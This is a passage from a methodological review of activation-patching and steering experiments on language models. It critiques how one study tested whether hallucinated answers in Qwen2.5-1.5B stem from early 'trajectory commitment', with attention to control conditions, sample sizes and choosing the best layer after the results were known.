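The size of the patch also needs a control, because the source and target states may differ more at change points than elsewhere. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares each steering direction with 100 random directions of the same length and ten irrelevant ones derived from word pairs. A direction counts as causal only if it clearly outperforms both sets. For a change point, one could add a random vector with the same length as the difference between source and target, and also patch in a state from another text on the original topic.

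The test would have to be fairly large. If patches redirect the text in 30 per cent of trials at change points and 20 per cent at control positions, detecting the difference with a probability of 80 per cent takes about 290 independent trials of each kind. Repeated continuations of the same text are not independent. The layer needs to be chosen on separate texts, because the best result among dozens of layers will look impressive by chance.

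No published study appears to have run this test. In *modelling trajectories interim results*, the AI Safety Camp team found breaks but did not intervene at them. Wang and colleagues changed the text instead of the hidden states, as did Bigelow and colleagues. Harrasse and colleagues steered at fixed intervals instead of at detected switches. Zur and colleagues' steering experiment came closer, but it did not compare change points with matched controls.

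### Patching where answers diverge

The closest experiment is probably in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026), which studies hallucinations, or fluent but false statements, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akarlar chose token positions by comparing the model's predictions across runs. The experiment sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence that places the Amazon in Europe. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two false answers.

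The model's predictions for the first token are identical for both kinds of answer because both start from the same prompt. After that token, the predictions diverged abruptly for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar interprets this jump as an early commitment to a true or false answer, but it doesn't show that the model's internal processing changed abruptly before the model wrote a different word. The texts can first differ at the first generated token, and predictions normally diverge as soon as the texts do.

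Akarlar then exchanged states between correct and false answers to eight prompts, with three trials each. Inserting a state from a false answer turned as many as 87.5 per cent of the correct answers into false ones. Inserting a state from a correct answer corrected at most 33.3 per cent of the false answers. For comparison, 10.4 per cent of new answers were correct without any patch, and 12.5 per cent were correct with a state from an unrelated prompt or from another false answer.

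The study describes false answers as a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave. But the model nearly always failed on these prompts anyway, so a patch that merely disturbed a correct answer could easily make it false. The study used unrelated states as controls only in attempts to correct false answers, not in attempts to make correct ones false, so the 87.5 per cent is weak evidence that the inserted states had a specific effect.

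The experiment also varied the position of the patch, the comparison most relevant to change points. Correct answers became false about equally often at all five positions tested, in 58 to 67 per cent of trials, so the point of divergence had no special importance in that direction. Patching corrected false answers most often right after the first token, in 29.2 per cent of trials, and the rate fell to 12.5 per cent two tokens later. This would fit a short period in which the model's answer can still be corrected, but the difference is only four trials out of 24.

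The highest correction rate may overstate the patch's effect because the best layer was chosen after the results were known. Corrections averaged 16 per cent over the 28 layers. If that were the true rate at every layer, and the layers were independent, at least one would still reach 33 per cent more than half the time. The success rate of the same patch, at layer 20 right after the first token, also varied between tests. It was 33.3 per cent in the comparison with controls, 29.2 per cent in the test of positions, and 12.5 per cent in a test of longer patches, which is no better than the controls.
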